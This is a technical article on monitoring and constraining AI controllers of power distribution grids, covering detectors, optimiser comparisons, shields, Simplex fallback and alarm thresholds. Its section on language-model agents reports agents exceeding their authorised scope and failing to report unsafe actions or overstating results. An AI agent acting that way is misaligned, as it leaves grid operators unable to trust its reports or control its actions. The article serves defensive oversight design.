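| Mahalanobis distance | Current state with training states | 0.827 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several predictions with each other | 0.864 |
| Prediction error | Predicted next state with the actual one | 0.911 |

Prediction error did best of these four because it uses what happened after the command. For the same reason, unlike the other three, it can't stop the first bad command.

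The best detector, which scored 0.958, compared each prediction error with the normal error at the same point in the task and averaged the results over 20 steps. A utility could copy the comparison by using a separate normal range for each hour of the day, but it would have to shorten the averaging, because an hourly controller would take 20 hours to complete 20 steps.

When judging detectors, it also matters which times are compared, because many scores rise during a run even when nothing is wrong. When Mittag and colleagues compared late scores with early ones from the same run, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to find faults in runs that had none. None of these tasks involved a grid, and most of the faults were in the sensors, so the detectors may rank differently for unusual weather or demand.

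### Comparison with a conventional optimiser

A conventional optimiser uses the network equations to search for the cheapest settings that respect every limit. The monitor can run one alongside the AI controller and compare the results. It should compare costs, since very different settings can be almost equally good:

gap = [*f*(*a*) − *f*(*a*<sub>ref</sub>)] / *f*(*a*<sub>ref</sub>)

Here *a* is the controller's command, *a*<sub>ref</sub> is the optimiser's, and *f* is the predicted cost. If the controller's command would cost €412 over the day and the optimiser's €400, the gap is 3%. The monitor raises an alarm when the gap is much larger than it was during acceptance tests, or when the controller's command would break a limit.

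*A Data-Driven Real-Time Optimal Power Flow Algorithm Using Local Feedback* (2025) evaluates a learned feeder controller in a similar way, but uses the absolute difference in cost. A monitor should keep the sign of the difference, because the optimiser may find only a locally best answer on a complicated feeder, and a lower cost from the controller is not a fault.

The optimiser must also plan as far ahead as the controller does. If the controller charges the batteries at noon for use in the evening, an optimiser that plans only an hour ahead will count the charging as a pointless expense, and the monitor will raise a false alarm every sunny day.

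On large transmission networks, the full optimisation may be too slow to repeat for every decision. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) uses duality to avoid it in most cases. The problem of choosing the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand has a companion "dual" problem, and any valid solution to the dual gives a lower limit on the cost of the best possible dispatch. If the learned dispatch costs €10,150 and the dual gives €10,000, the learned dispatch is at most 1.5% more expensive than the best one, which does not need to be computed.

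The system accepts a learned dispatch if it can certify a small enough gap, and otherwise calls a conventional solver. With a maximum gap of 2%, it ran more than 1,000 times faster than the solver alone. The bound holds even if the network that proposes the dual solution is poorly trained, because a poor dual solution only loosens the bound and sends more cases to the solver.

An hourly feeder controller doesn't need this speed, so the utility can run the full optimiser every time and might reasonably ask why it needs the AI controller at all. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (Akter and Nazaripouya, 2026) gives the usual answer, which is that optimisers rely heavily on complete and accurate network data that real feeders often lack. This also makes the optimiser a weaker check, because where the data are wrong, a large gap may mean that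 the controller has learned something about the feeder that the optimiser's model leaves out.

Comparing the controller with an optimiser is most useful for detecting an incomplete reward. A controller that moves the tap changer every hour to save a trivial amount is operating in familiar conditions, so an ensemble would agree and the inputs would look normal. Comparison with an optimiser whose cost formula includes wear would show a persistent gap. Akter and Nazaripouya include a wear term for capacitor banks, which adds a cost each time a bank switches on or off.

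### Zhang's test on two distribution networks

In a September 2026 preprint, Zhang tested an ensemble score on two simulated distribution networks. The controller ran each network for a day at a time in hourly steps.

| | Medium-voltage network | Low-voltage network |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Model of a 20 kV network with two substations | European test feeder at 416 V with 907 buses |
| Solar units | 51 | 51 |
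| Other generators | 102 | 102 |
| Batteries | 10 | 13 |
| Capacitor banks | 10 | 10 |
| Tap-changing transformers | 2 | 1 |

The controller has an "actor" that chooses the commands and several "critics" that predict the total future reward, after penalties for breaking voltage and loading limits. Each critic predicts a probability distribution of that total. Zhang ran every critic several times with random parts of its neural network switched off, a technique called dropout. On the medium-voltage network, five critics run four times each gave 20 distributions for each decision.

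The epistemic score measures how far these distributions lie from their average:

EU = (1/*B*) Σ *W*(*P*<sub>b</sub>, *P*\*)²

where *B* is the number of distributions, *P*<sub>b</sub> one of them, and *P*\* their average. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, which compares two distributions point by point along their range, the median with the median and the worst 5% with the worst 5%. If all the distributions have the same shape and differ only in their averages, EU is simply the variance of those averages, as in the cost example. The score for randomness, AU, is the average variance within the distributions. To stop the critics from converging on the same answer, Zhang added a term to their training that rewards differences between them.

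Zhang then created several kinds of unfamiliar conditions:

- **False readings**, from random noise or from attackers. Some attackers had full access to the trained model, and others could only query it.
- **Unusual days**, with surges in demand, failures of solar output, price spikes or steep evening ramps.
- **Distorted daily curves**, which kept a similar total but changed the timing of demand and sunshine.
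- **Real records from elsewhere**, including household demand in London and US weather data.
- **Mild variations** that a neural network generated from the training days.

On the medium-voltage network, the score was clearly higher in all the unfamiliar conditions shown than on ordinary days. The increase was small for the mild variations and distorted curves, and much larger for heavy noise and the real records. The score also generally rose as attackers altered the readings further. These attackers tried to lower the predicted reward or raise the predicted penalties, and Zhang did not test an attacker who also tries to keep the score low.

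Zhang cites corroded connectors and ageing cables as reasons for needing such a score. But none of the scenarios changed the network itself, so the tests provide no evidence that the score would detect either problem.

On the low-voltage network, Zhang compared the ensemble with four simpler detectors that use features from inside the actor's neural network to measure how unusual the situation is. The last column gives the false-alarm rate when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of unfamiliar cases.

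| Detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 11 | 0.986 | 5.8% |
| Ensemble of 9 | 0.981 | 5.9% |
| Ensemble of 7 | 0.971 | 6.1% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 0.979 | 7.8% |
| Density estimate | 0.977 | 5.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.976 | 6.0% |
| Mixture of four normal distributions | 0.973 | 6.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.967 | 8.4% |

The density estimate did better than the ensemble of seven and almost as well as the largest ensemble. A utility that only wanted to detect unfamiliar days would have little reason to train 11 critics.

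### Why unfamiliar and harmful differ

Researchers often judge an epistemic score by how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in machine learning, describes this test as a proxy for the score's quality. Zhang's next comparison shows that the proxy can be misleading.

For each test day, Zhang calculated how much reward the controller lost compared with a reference policy, and how much more it was penalized for breaking limits. The rank correlation between the score and the loss is 1 if days with higher scores always have larger losses, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

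| Detector | Correlation with lost reward | Correlation with extra penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Density estimate | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| Nearest neighbours | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| Mixture of four normal distributions | −0.22 | 0.04 |
| Mahalanobis distance | −0.16 | 0.08 |

The simpler detectors could identify unfamiliar days but not predict whether the controller would handle them badly. Their correlations also varied widely between trained models, so the small negative values are not evidence that less familiar days are safer.

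Distance from the training data depends on how unusual an input is, whether or not that input affects the outcome. Suppose the evening electricity price on the example feeder is three times higher than any in the training data. The inputs are very unfamiliar, but discharging the batteries is still the right decision, and the controller will probably make it. Another day is closer to the training data but more dangerous. Demand is only 2% above the training range, but the voltage at the end of the feeder is already 0.951 p.u., and a slightly wrong battery setting pushes it below the limit.

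The critics have an advantage here because they predict reward and penalties. If they all predict a good outcome for the high-price evening, they agree and the score stays low. Their disagreement grows when the unfamiliar part of the situation affects the result. Even so, with a correlation of 0.61, the score ranks many days in the wrong order.

Familiar inputs can also lead to harm. Klamkin and colleagues note that learned dispatch models with average gaps below 1% can have gaps orders of magnitude larger on some inputs within their training range. These inputs would be close to the training data, so a distance measure would not flag them. An ensemble might catch some of them, and comparing the model's output with an optimiser's would catch them all if the optimiser's network model were right.

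A monitor can try to predict failure directly, but this gets harder as the controller improves. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which controllers of a simulated transmission grid could warn an operator when they had low confidence. A warning was valid if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a failure, and each warning used up part of a limited budget for the operator's attention. The winning controller failed in 8 of 24 week-long scenarios and gave a valid warning before 5 of those failures.

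Marot and colleagues also tried a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. In 24 scenarios that ended in failure, the rule gave a valid warning in 14 for a controller that did nothing, but in only 10 for one that took corrective action. Simulating further line losses raised the figures to 21 and 13. The active controller often resolved the overloads that had set off the alarm, then failed later for more complicated reasons. A monitor tuned on a weak controller may therefore do worse on a stronger one that replaces it.

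### Using the score to hand over control

Zhang also used the ensemble score to decide when an optimiser should take over from the AI controller. To set the threshold, Zhang collected simulated situations in which the controller did much worse than the reference policy. A "miss tolerance" of 10% sets the threshold so that 90% of those situations score above it.

| Miss tolerance | Test episodes with fallback | Gap in penalties removed |
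|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

At the stricter setting, the fallback also removed 90.7% of the gap in reward.

These figures are less impressive when compared with handing over episodes at random. If the optimiser closes the gap wherever it runs, handing over a random 75.8% of episodes would remove about 75.8% of the gap. Using the score removed roughly 18 percentage points more than random selection at the 10% tolerance, and 26 more at 20%. The score does identify worse episodes, but the optimiser still ran most of the time. How often it would run on a real feeder would depend on how often unfamiliar days occur, and the results do not include a separate figure for ordinary days.

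The optimiser also used the same network model and device limits as the simulated controller's environment. It would not have this advantage in service, because models of real feeders can contain wrong phase labels and outdated records.

Each threshold applies to only one trained ensemble, because the raw scores of independently trained ensembles are not comparable. A utility that accepts an updated controller from its vendor would have to set a new threshold before relying on the monitor.

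The larger weakness is that the critics are part of the controller. They learned from the same simulated experience as the actor and read the same inputs. If a stuck meter reports an ordinary voltage, the actor may choose the wrong command while all the critics predict that it will work well. The score is therefore useful alongside a check on the meters but cannot replace one.

### What the logs of language-model agents can show

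These methods are hard to apply to a language-model agent. A utility will rarely have the agent's training data, and no optimiser can compute the correct response to a maintenance note. The utility can still record every command and tool call and compare them with a written scope of authority.

Suppose an agent on the example feeder may read any battery's charge and propose schedules for batteries 1 to 10, up to 0.5 MW each and 2 MW in total per hour. The monitor can check each call as follows:

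| Logged call | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the charge of battery 4 | Within scope |
| Propose discharging battery 4 at 0.4 MW | Within scope |
| Propose discharging battery 4 at 0.9 MW | Exceeds the limit for one battery |
| Propose 0.5 MW from a fifth battery in the same hour | Exceeds the hourly total |
| Request a tap change | Equipment outside scope |

The monitor must keep a running record, as the fifth battery shows. Each proposal would be acceptable alone, so the monitor needs the earlier entries to detect that the agent has used up its allowance.

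*Agenra* (2026) presents a language for writing such rules and a program that checks each call before it runs. The agent can request a call but can't change the rules or issue its own approvals. The utility has to protect the checking program from modification, and developers must describe correctly what each tool does. If a tool labelled "read battery status" can also reset the battery, the check will pass and the log will show a permitted call.

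A permitted call may still fail. *Agenra* counts the call against the agent's allowance even if the outcome is unknown, and does not undo anything. The log should therefore record each call with the equipment's measured response, so that an investigator can tell what happened on the feeder as well as what the agent requested.

Written rules are more dependable here than a second language model that judges authority by reading the conversation. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested such a monitor on 24 authorised actions and 24 matching unauthorised ones. When outside text agreed with the user's request, the monitor flagged 4 of the authorised actions and 21 of the unauthorised ones. When the text conflicted with the request, the monitor flagged all 48 actions. In a separate test, it cut the attack success rate from 16% to 0%, but the share of useful tasks completed fell from 60% to 28%.

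The agent's own report is weaker evidence than either. *The Agent Knew* (2026) cites several studies in which agents failed to report unsafe actions or overstated what they had achieved. It also quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the company shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". A separate program should therefore write the log, and the agent should have no permission to edit it.

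An agent that misreads a forecast and discharges a battery at the wrong time breaks no rule, so nothing in the log will look wrong. The utility can check the agent's proposed battery schedules with the same voltage prediction and optimiser it uses for any other controller.

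## Choosing what an alarm sets off

The utility has to decide in advance what each kind of alarm on the example feeder will set off, because a voltage can leave its limits before anyone has time to discuss a response. Responses range from making a log entry to taking equipment out of use. Stronger responses prevent more harm when the alarm is right but generally cause more disruption when it is wrong.

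### Five responses

| Response | What happens on the example feeder | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The monitor saves the inputs, commands and readings for review | A few minutes of an engineer's time |
| Warn | The operator sees the alarm and its cause | An interruption, and less attention for the next alarm |
| Block | The monitor stops one set of commands, and the old settings stay | Up to an hour with outdated settings |
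| Hand over | A fallback controller runs the feeder | Higher running costs until the AI controller returns |
| Safe state | Equipment moves to fixed settings prepared in advance | Loss of voltage control, and possibly of supply |

The monitor should record every alarm, including those that set off a stronger response, because recording takes few resources. Recording alone is enough for slow problems, such as a small drift in the residuals, but it can't prevent harm that is minutes away.

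A warning alerts an operator, who can phone a technician or recognise that a street festival explains the unusual demand. But if the utility had 100 such feeders, each with 24 decisions a day, a false-alarm rate of 2% would produce 48 false warnings a day. An operator who has already checked 40 of them will probably check the next one less carefully.

Blocking a command can itself be unsafe, because the feeder keeps changing while its settings stay the same. Suppose a battery has been charging at 0.5 MW all afternoon. At six o'clock the controller orders it to stop, and the monitor wrongly blocks the order. If each megawatt changes the nearby voltage by 0.02 p.u., as in the earlier example, the charging lowers the voltage by 0.01 p.u. An evening voltage that would have been 0.955 p.u. is then 0.945 p.u., which is below the limit.

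The fallback controller could be the feeder's old conventional regulator. If running the feeder this way costs €450 a day instead of €400, ten unnecessary days a year add €500, far less than the cost of a damaged transformer. Frequent handovers are harder to justify. At Zhang's stricter threshold, the fallback optimiser ran about three-quarters of the test episodes, so a utility with similar results would be paying for an AI controller it seldom used. Each handover also moves equipment, so the fallback should keep control for some minimum period to prevent switching back and forth every few minutes.

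Unlike most machines, a feeder can't be made safe by stopping it, because its customers still need power. Suppose the prepared safe state sets every battery to zero. If a battery was charging at 0.5 MW to absorb surplus solar power at noon, stopping it raises the voltage by 0.01 p.u., perhaps from 1.045 to 1.055. The same mechanism spread the Iberian blackout. Engineers should therefore check a safe state against the network equations for a summer noon and a winter evening, and may need a different one for each. The utility should use the safe state only when it can trust neither controller, such as after an intrusion into the control system.

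The choice of response depends on how much time is left and how precisely the alarm identifies the problem. If the network equations predict that a command will break a voltage limit, the monitor can block that command. A high ensemble score indicates only that the controller may be in a situation it can't handle reliably, so blocking one command would achieve little, and a handover makes more sense. Excessive tap movements can wait a few days for an engineer to review them. Repeated alarms can also lead to a stronger response. For example, three blocked commands in a row could trigger a handover.

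### Blocking a single command

In the April preprint *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a shield on simulated transmission grids. At each step, the controller could do nothing or disconnect one line. The shield simulated the next step and rejected the proposed action if it would load any line above 98% of its limit. According to the appendix, the system then did nothing, although the main text describes a shield that searches for the safe action closest to the rejected one.

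Malik trained the controllers by reinforcement learning on a grid with 14 substations. Some had a single learned policy that chose actions directly. Others had two levels, where a learned policy proposed a goal for how the grid should be connected and a lower level carried it out. Malik tested the controllers on the training grid in normal conditions, on the same grid after a forced line outage, and on a larger grid with 59 lines that they had never encountered. Each episode lasted at most 200 steps.

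| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Blocked actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | One level, no shield | 164 | 0.92 | – |
| Normal conditions | One level, shield | 188 | 0.89 | Not reported |
| Line outage | One level, no shield | 50 | 1.21 | – |
| Line outage | One level, shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Line outage | Two levels, shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
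| Larger grid | One level, no shield | 200 | 0.88 | – |
| Larger grid | Shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Larger grid | Two levels, no shield | 200 | 0.98 | – |
| Larger grid | Two levels, shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

After a line outage, the shield tripled the survival time of the one-level controller. The shield rejected any action that it predicted would load a line past 0.98 of its limit, but the average peak loading was still 1.14, or 14% above the limit. This is probably because a shield of this kind can only veto actions, and if the outage has already overloaded a line, doing nothing leaves it overloaded. These results contradict Malik's description of safety in this design as a "runtime invariant", a condition that always holds.

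The two-level controller did best, but its shield blocked only one action every four episodes, so most of the improvement probably came from the controller itself. Malik does not report how the controller performed in the outage test without a shield, which would have settled the question.

Every controller kept the larger grid running to the end, so the test doesn't show whether a shield prevents collapse. The shield did reduce the two-level controller's peak loading from 0.98 to 0.87, but the one-level controller reached 0.88 without a shield. These averages appear to come from only five episodes each. The preprint also describes "shield only" in one place as a learned policy with a shield and in another as random actions with a shield. It still contains a drafting note about missing charts, which is another reason to treat its results as provisional.

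The shield, like Zhang's optimiser, could use the simulator's own model of the grid. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast, reliable substitute for that model, and that checking one step ahead can miss overloads that develop later.

A utility can still use two ideas from the study. It should give its shield prepared alternatives, such as the fallback controller's settings for that hour, so that the shield doesn't always have to keep the old settings when it blocks a command. The utility should also count blocked commands, because a controller that triggers its shield 24 times in 200 steps is handling its limits poorly, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

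### Handing over while recovery is possible

The standard design for a handover is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that Simplex was originally a way to test complex new controllers safely and update them while the system was running. The architecture has three parts: an advanced controller that performs well but is not guaranteed to be safe, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that selects which one runs the system.

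The monitor must switch while the trusted controller can still recover. Let *R* be the set of states from which the trusted controller would keep every voltage within limits. If the feeder is in state *x* and the AI controller proposes command *a*, the monitor accepts the command only if

*f*(*x*, *a*) ∈ *R*

where *f* predicts the state that the feeder will have reached by the time the trusted controller could take over. This is stricter than checking that the predicted voltages are legal. A voltage of 1.049 p.u. is within the limits, but if it is rising quickly, the fallback controller may be unable to stop it before 1.05.

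Whether a state is in *R* can depend on how full the batteries are as well as on voltage. The fallback controller might rely on charging the batteries to bring down a high voltage, but a 1 MWh battery that is 90% full can charge at 0.5 MW for only 12 minutes. An AI controller that fills every battery by noon may therefore leave the fallback controller unable to correct a high voltage later, even though every voltage on the feeder is normal at the time.

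Engineers can work out *R* in advance or while the system runs. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the trade-off. A region computed in advance has to hold in all circumstances, so it is small, and the monitor takes control away from the advanced controller more often than necessary. A region computed for the present circumstances can be larger, but small onboard computers may be too slow to calculate it. The paper's method measures the properties of the trusted controllers beforehand and uses them to build the region as conditions change. A vehicle using this method to follow a path stayed within a metre of it, and the trusted controllers had to step in only about once per run, for roughly a second at most.

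The AI controller on the example feeder acts once an hour, so the monitor has plenty of time to run simulations before accepting a command. It can simulate the next hour with the fallback controller taking over after a couple of minutes, and repeat the simulation for a sudden break in the clouds and for an unexpected rise in demand.

Some versions of Simplex try to avoid unnecessary handovers by sharing information between the controllers. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cites an earlier design in which the trusted controller sends limited information to the advanced one. A utility could similarly tell the AI controller which limit its command would have broken and let it propose a different command.

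### How early the alarm must come

Suppose the sky clears just after the AI controller has made its hourly decision, and the extra solar output raises the voltage by up to 0.005 p.u. a minute. The monitor takes up to a minute to detect the problem, and switching to the fallback controller takes another half-minute. In those 1.5 minutes, the voltage can rise by

0.005 × 1.5 = 0.0075 p.u.

To stay under 1.05 p.u., the alarm must therefore come by

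1.05 − 0.0075 = 1.0425 p.u.

This assumes that the fallback controller stops the rise as soon as it takes over. If it relies on a tap changer that waits 30 seconds before moving, the total delay is two minutes, and the alarm must come by the time the meter reads 1.04 p.u. If the meter might also read 0.002 p.u. too low, the alarm must come by a reading of 1.038 p.u.

The same calculation determines whether a warning is enough. An operator who needs ten minutes to respond would need the warning when the voltage was still 0.05 p.u. below the limit, at the nominal 1.00 p.u., so the warning would sound for much of every day. If the voltage can rise by only 0.0005 p.u. a minute, a warning at 1.045 p.u. is early enough, and no automatic handover is necessary.

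No alarm threshold can prevent a sudden jump in voltage. If the voltage is 1.042 and the controller switches on a capacitor bank that adds 0.010, the voltage reaches 1.052 before the monitor takes its next reading. Only checking the command before it goes out can prevent this, so the feeder needs a shield as well as a fallback controller.

A fixed threshold of 1.0425 also causes needless handovers, because a voltage that sits at 1.044 all afternoon is harmless. The monitor could instead raise the alarm when

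*V* + 1.5*r* ≥ 1.05

where *V* is the present voltage and *r* its measured rise per minute. A steady 1.044 no longer triggers the alarm, while 1.040 rising at 0.007 a minute does. The difficulty is measuring *r*. For a meter like the one in the capacitor-bank check, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 0.0028 p.u., more than half of the fastest expected rise in a minute. Averaging several readings helps, but only if the meter reports every few seconds.

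Engineers also have to be careful about where they get the maximum rate of rise. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) explains that these designs are attractive mainly because the safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe enough) can rest on the monitor and the fallback instead of the AI controller. The vendor could then retrain the controller without the utility having to repeat the argument. But the paper warns that a natural and widely used way of certifying such systems makes the safety case depend on the controller again.

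If the example feeder's maximum rate of 0.005 p.u. a minute comes from records of the present controller, it reflects only how that controller operates. A retrained controller might ramp several batteries together and raise the voltage by 0.01 p.u. a minute. With an alarm at 1.0425 p.u., the voltage would then reach 1.0575 p.u. The maximum rate should be based on the equipment, as the fastest rise that the sun, the customers and all 21 settings could cause together.

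### Whether proofs could replace monitoring

Shields and fallback controllers limit the harm from an AI controller that nobody can fully verify. In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Dalrymple (2025) argues that critical infrastructure needs stronger protection than these. He directs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British research funding agency ARIA, so he is also arguing for his own project.

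One critic gives three reasons why testing and monitoring are inadequate. First, tests cover a tiny fraction of what can happen. A controller that can handle each problem separately may fail when a transformer overheats in a heatwave just as clouds cut solar output. Second, fixes for the failures that tests find often create new problems. For example, a rule that stops an AI from shutting down power plants when demand is high could also stop a necessary emergency shutdown. Third, good results in tested conditions do not establish how a system will behave in untested ones.

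The third point is especially strong for rare failures. Dalrymple mentions that nuclear safety standards often require less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure per year. Engineers would need about 30,000 years of operation without a failure to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence from operating experience alone. Even with 1,000 identical feeders, this would take about 30 years, and the vendor would have retrained the controller many times by then.

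Dalrymple proposes that experts, with help from AI, write safety requirements such as a minimum voltage as precise mathematical statements. An AI system must then prove that its actions will meet these requirements under all the conditions in a mathematical model of the grid. A separate program checks the proof, and the operator deploys the system only if the check succeeds. In June 2025 he said his teams were still developing the mathematical languages for this.

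A proof about a model of a feeder applies to the real feeder only while the two match. Suppose that in the model, each megawatt from a battery raises the nearby voltage by 0.02 p.u., and the voltage is now 1.038 p.u. A proof could show that discharging at 0.5 MW is safe because it raises the voltage only to 1.048, which is within the limit. But if the model's figure came from a wrong record and the true figure is 0.03, the voltage will reach 1.053 and exceed the limit, even though every step of the proof is correct.

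Dalrymple accepts this and limits the guarantee to settings that are consistent with the model. In his scheme, operators use continuous runtime monitoring to check that the settings stay consistent. The scheme therefore still needs a monitor, which has the same weaknesses as any other. In the battery example, a command of 0.1 MW would reveal an error of only 0.001 p.u. The monitor might have to average over many small commands to detect the wrong record before a large command did harm.

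A proof would still make the monitor's job easier, because it comes with a list of assumptions to check. Proving something about a simple fallback controller is also much more practical than proving it about a large neural network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) takes this approach, describing the purpose of a Simplex-style layer as restricting what the learned controller may do so that nobody has to verify it completely. For the example feeder, engineers could try to prove that the fallback controller recovers from every state in *R*, given stated ranges of sunshine, demand and line properties. The monitor would then check that the feeder is in *R* and that those ranges still hold.

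### What the security agencies recommend

The most detailed official advice on these choices is voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, published it in December 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

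The agencies ask operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They also want every process that uses AI to have a failsafe that can return it to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for when this happens. Staff should know in advance how to bypass or replace the AI system, and should keep practising manual operation, since people who rely on AI for years may lose the skill. A utility that names a retired regulator as its fallback should therefore check that the regulator still works and that someone on the night shift knows how to run it.

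The agencies recommend recording the AI's inputs and outputs under a different identity from those of human users and other machines. They advise operators to define a known good state and safe operating bounds, and to use anomaly detection to find drift and security problems. They also warn that false alarms can distract operators and shut down equipment unnecessarily.

The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI can invent plausible but false information. On the example feeder, a language model might summarise an alarm for the operator, but it should not decide whether to block a command or hand over control. The agencies are more open to small predictive models near the equipment, and mention local anomaly detection as an existing use.

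Human approval and fast response can conflict. The agencies recognise that a problem with an AI in active control can escalate before operators notice it, and suggest safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors as points at which a person can intervene. That may work for an hourly command, which the utility can hold for a minute, but it cannot work for a voltage that will break its limit in 90 seconds. In that case, staff must decide earlier, when they approve the threshold and the fallback.

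### What EU law requires

In the European Union, some of these recommendations will become legal duties. The AI Act imposes them on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, including safety components in the supply of electricity. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them. A summary by the European Parliament gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, the category that includes electricity supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

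The developer of a high-risk system must use training and test data that meet quality criteria, write technical documentation, run a quality management system and follow a plan for monitoring the system after sale. The system must also allow human oversight. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, most systems in use before December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly. A utility that installs a new version of its controller after that date should therefore check whether the exemption still applies.

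It is less clear whether a monitor counts as a safety component, but one that stops dangerous commands seems to. The amended law covers any component whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, and any whose failure would endanger them. The amendments exclude AI used solely for purposes such as optimising performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An AI controller used only to save money could therefore still qualify if its mistakes could hurt someone. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, an entry in a database of policy changes, reports that the exclusion applies only from 2 August 2028, eight months after the duties begin.

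The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the term more narrowly. According to McCann FitzGerald's summary of the draft, the system must directly protect the physical infrastructure, and the government must have designated the company using it as a "critical entity". The protective functions include detecting situations that may lead directly to physical harm and supervising another system that performs a safety function.

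In its draft examples for electricity, the European Commission treats anomaly detection as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown procedures. It does not treat a system that only warns the control centre of a coming outage as high-risk, because the warning is one precaution among several and is not essential for safe operation. Both systems detect anomalies and inform an operator, so the difference seems to be how much the operator depends on them.

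On that reading, the high-risk duties would probably apply to a monitor that blocks commands or hands over control, provided the utility is a critical entity, but probably not to one that only records or warns. But if a utility is allowed to run its AI controller only because a monitor is watching it, it would be hard to argue that the monitor is not essential, even if it only sends warnings.

Under the draft guidelines, adding human involvement does not change what a system is for, so it cannot by itself remove the system from the high-risk class. Selling the controller and the monitor separately may also make no difference, because the guidelines treat several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision.

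The draft guidelines may still change. The Commission published them before the amending law took effect and, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy, has promised a final version by the end of 2026. Whatever the final version says, the Act applies only to AI, so it probably doesn't cover a shield that uses only the network equations to predict voltages and compares them with fixed limits.

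## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

The utility has to choose the score at which the monitor raises an alarm, whatever response the alarm triggers. A lower threshold catches more harmful days on the example feeder but raises more false alarms on normal days. Only a better detector or better data can reduce both missed harmful days and false alarms.

Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. They run the detector on labelled days, try every threshold, and plot the share of abnormal days detected against the false-alarm rate. AUROC, used earlier to compare detectors, is the area under this curve.

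AUROC is a poor guide to choosing a threshold because it averages over all of them. Four-fifths of the ROC curve's horizontal axis covers false-alarm rates above 20%, which no utility would accept. *The Elephant in the Room* (Liu and Paparrizos, 2024) shows a detector that scores 0.97 although it misses two anomalies. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection is more useful because it describes a single threshold that a utility might choose.

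### Why most alarms are false

Neither measure depends on how rare harm is, but the value of an alarm does. Suppose a utility has 1,000 feeders and scores each one daily, and that one feeder-day in 1,000 is harmful. The monitor has a false-alarm rate of 5.8% at 95% detection, the best result in Zhang's tests. On an average day, it raises

999 × 0.058 ≈ 58 false alarms

and 0.95 true ones. The share of alarms that are real is

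0.95 / (0.95 + 57.9) ≈ 1.6%

This is probably optimistic, because Zhang measured how well the detector caught unfamiliar days, and harmful days may be harder to detect. The false-alarm rate also varied by about one percentage point between trained models, which would add or remove about ten false alarms a day. If the monitor scored every hourly decision and had the same false-alarm rate, it would raise nearly 1,400 false alarms a day.

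If harm is ten times rarer, the number of false alarms stays the same, but only 0.16% of alarms are real. If a heatwave makes one feeder in 50 harmful, about a quarter of alarms are real. A utility could therefore investigate more alarms on days when forecasts show a higher risk of harm.

A stricter threshold helps, but the detector then misses more harmful days. To estimate the effect, suppose the scores of normal and harmful days follow two normal distributions with the same spread and averages 3.2 standard deviations apart. These distributions reproduce the 5.8% and give an AUROC of 0.988, close to Zhang's 0.986.

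| Harmful days detected | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 15.9% | 158 | 0.6% |
| 95% | 5.8% | 58 | 1.6% |
| 88% | 2.3% | 23 | 3.7% |
| 76% | 0.62% | 6 | 11% |
| 58% | 0.13% | 1 | 30% |

Even the strictest of these thresholds produces more false alarms than true ones, and it misses 42% of harmful days.

A high share of false alarms matters less if the response is cheap and automatic. In the earlier example, running a feeder on its fallback controller for a day cost an extra €50. At 95% detection, the utility would pay for about 59 handovers a day, or €2,900. If a missed harmful day costs €20,000 on average and a handover always prevents the harm, misses add €1,000 a day, for a total of about €3,900. The total falls to €3,500 at 88% detection and rises to €5,200 at 76%. With no monitor, the total would be €20,000. The utility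 should choose a threshold that gives close to 88% detection, even though more than 96% of the handovers would be unnecessary.

If a missed harmful day costs €100,000, the 95% threshold becomes the cheapest in the table. The right threshold depends on the response to an alarm and on the cost of a miss, so a utility that uses one score for both warnings and handovers will probably need two thresholds.

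### How many alarms people can handle

Investigating 58 false alarms a day would take more than 19 hours at 20 minutes each. ISA-18.2, an alarm-management standard for refineries and other process plants, treats about 150 alarms a day as acceptable for one operator and about 300 as the most one person can manage. But many process alarms have a known response, such as closing a valve, while an operator who sees a high anomaly score first has to find out what is unusual.

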